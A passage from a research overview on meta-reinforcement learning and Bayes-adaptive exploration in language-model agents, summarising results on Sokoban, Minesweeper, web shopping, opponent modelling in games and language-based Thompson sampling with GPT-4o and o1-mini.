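The case for Bayes-adaptive training is clearer when a language model acts in an environment that responds to its actions. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains a model to maximise its reward over several attempts at the same task, as RL² does. After each attempt, the model writes a reflection on the feedback and uses that reflection in the next attempt, while its weights stay fixed. This training improved performance over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14% in Minesweeper and 19% in a simulated online shop. The trained models also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

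Minesweeper hides its mines, so even a perfectly trained agent would need to gather information. Sokoban shows the whole board, so improvement on a second attempt fits the idea that an agent can be uncertain about a fully visible problem. However, a second attempt also gives the agent more time to compute a solution.

Uncertainty can also come from other players. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends meta-reinforcement learning to games in which a language model has to discover and exploit an opponent's strategy. Yang, Xu and colleagues train the model against a varied population of agents and report that it generalises well to new opponents. The opponent's strategy is hidden in both training and testing, so the problem is closer to a latent MDP than to uncertainty caused by limited data.

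Arumugam and Griffiths use language models to explore without training them for it. Their version of Thompson sampling uses them to describe in writing what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, to propose a specific environment that fits the description, and to choose actions as if the proposal were true. In Wordle, for example, a proposal is a possible target word. The written description stands in for the posterior, and the agent updates it after each episode.

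In an environment with random transitions, the agent's total loss with GPT-4o grew in proportion to the number of episodes, so it never learned to act well. With o1-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length, the loss was similar to that of the classical algorithm. Performance still deteriorated in larger random environments, which Arumugam and Griffiths attribute to the models' poor planning, a problem that a better description of the agent's uncertainty would not fix.
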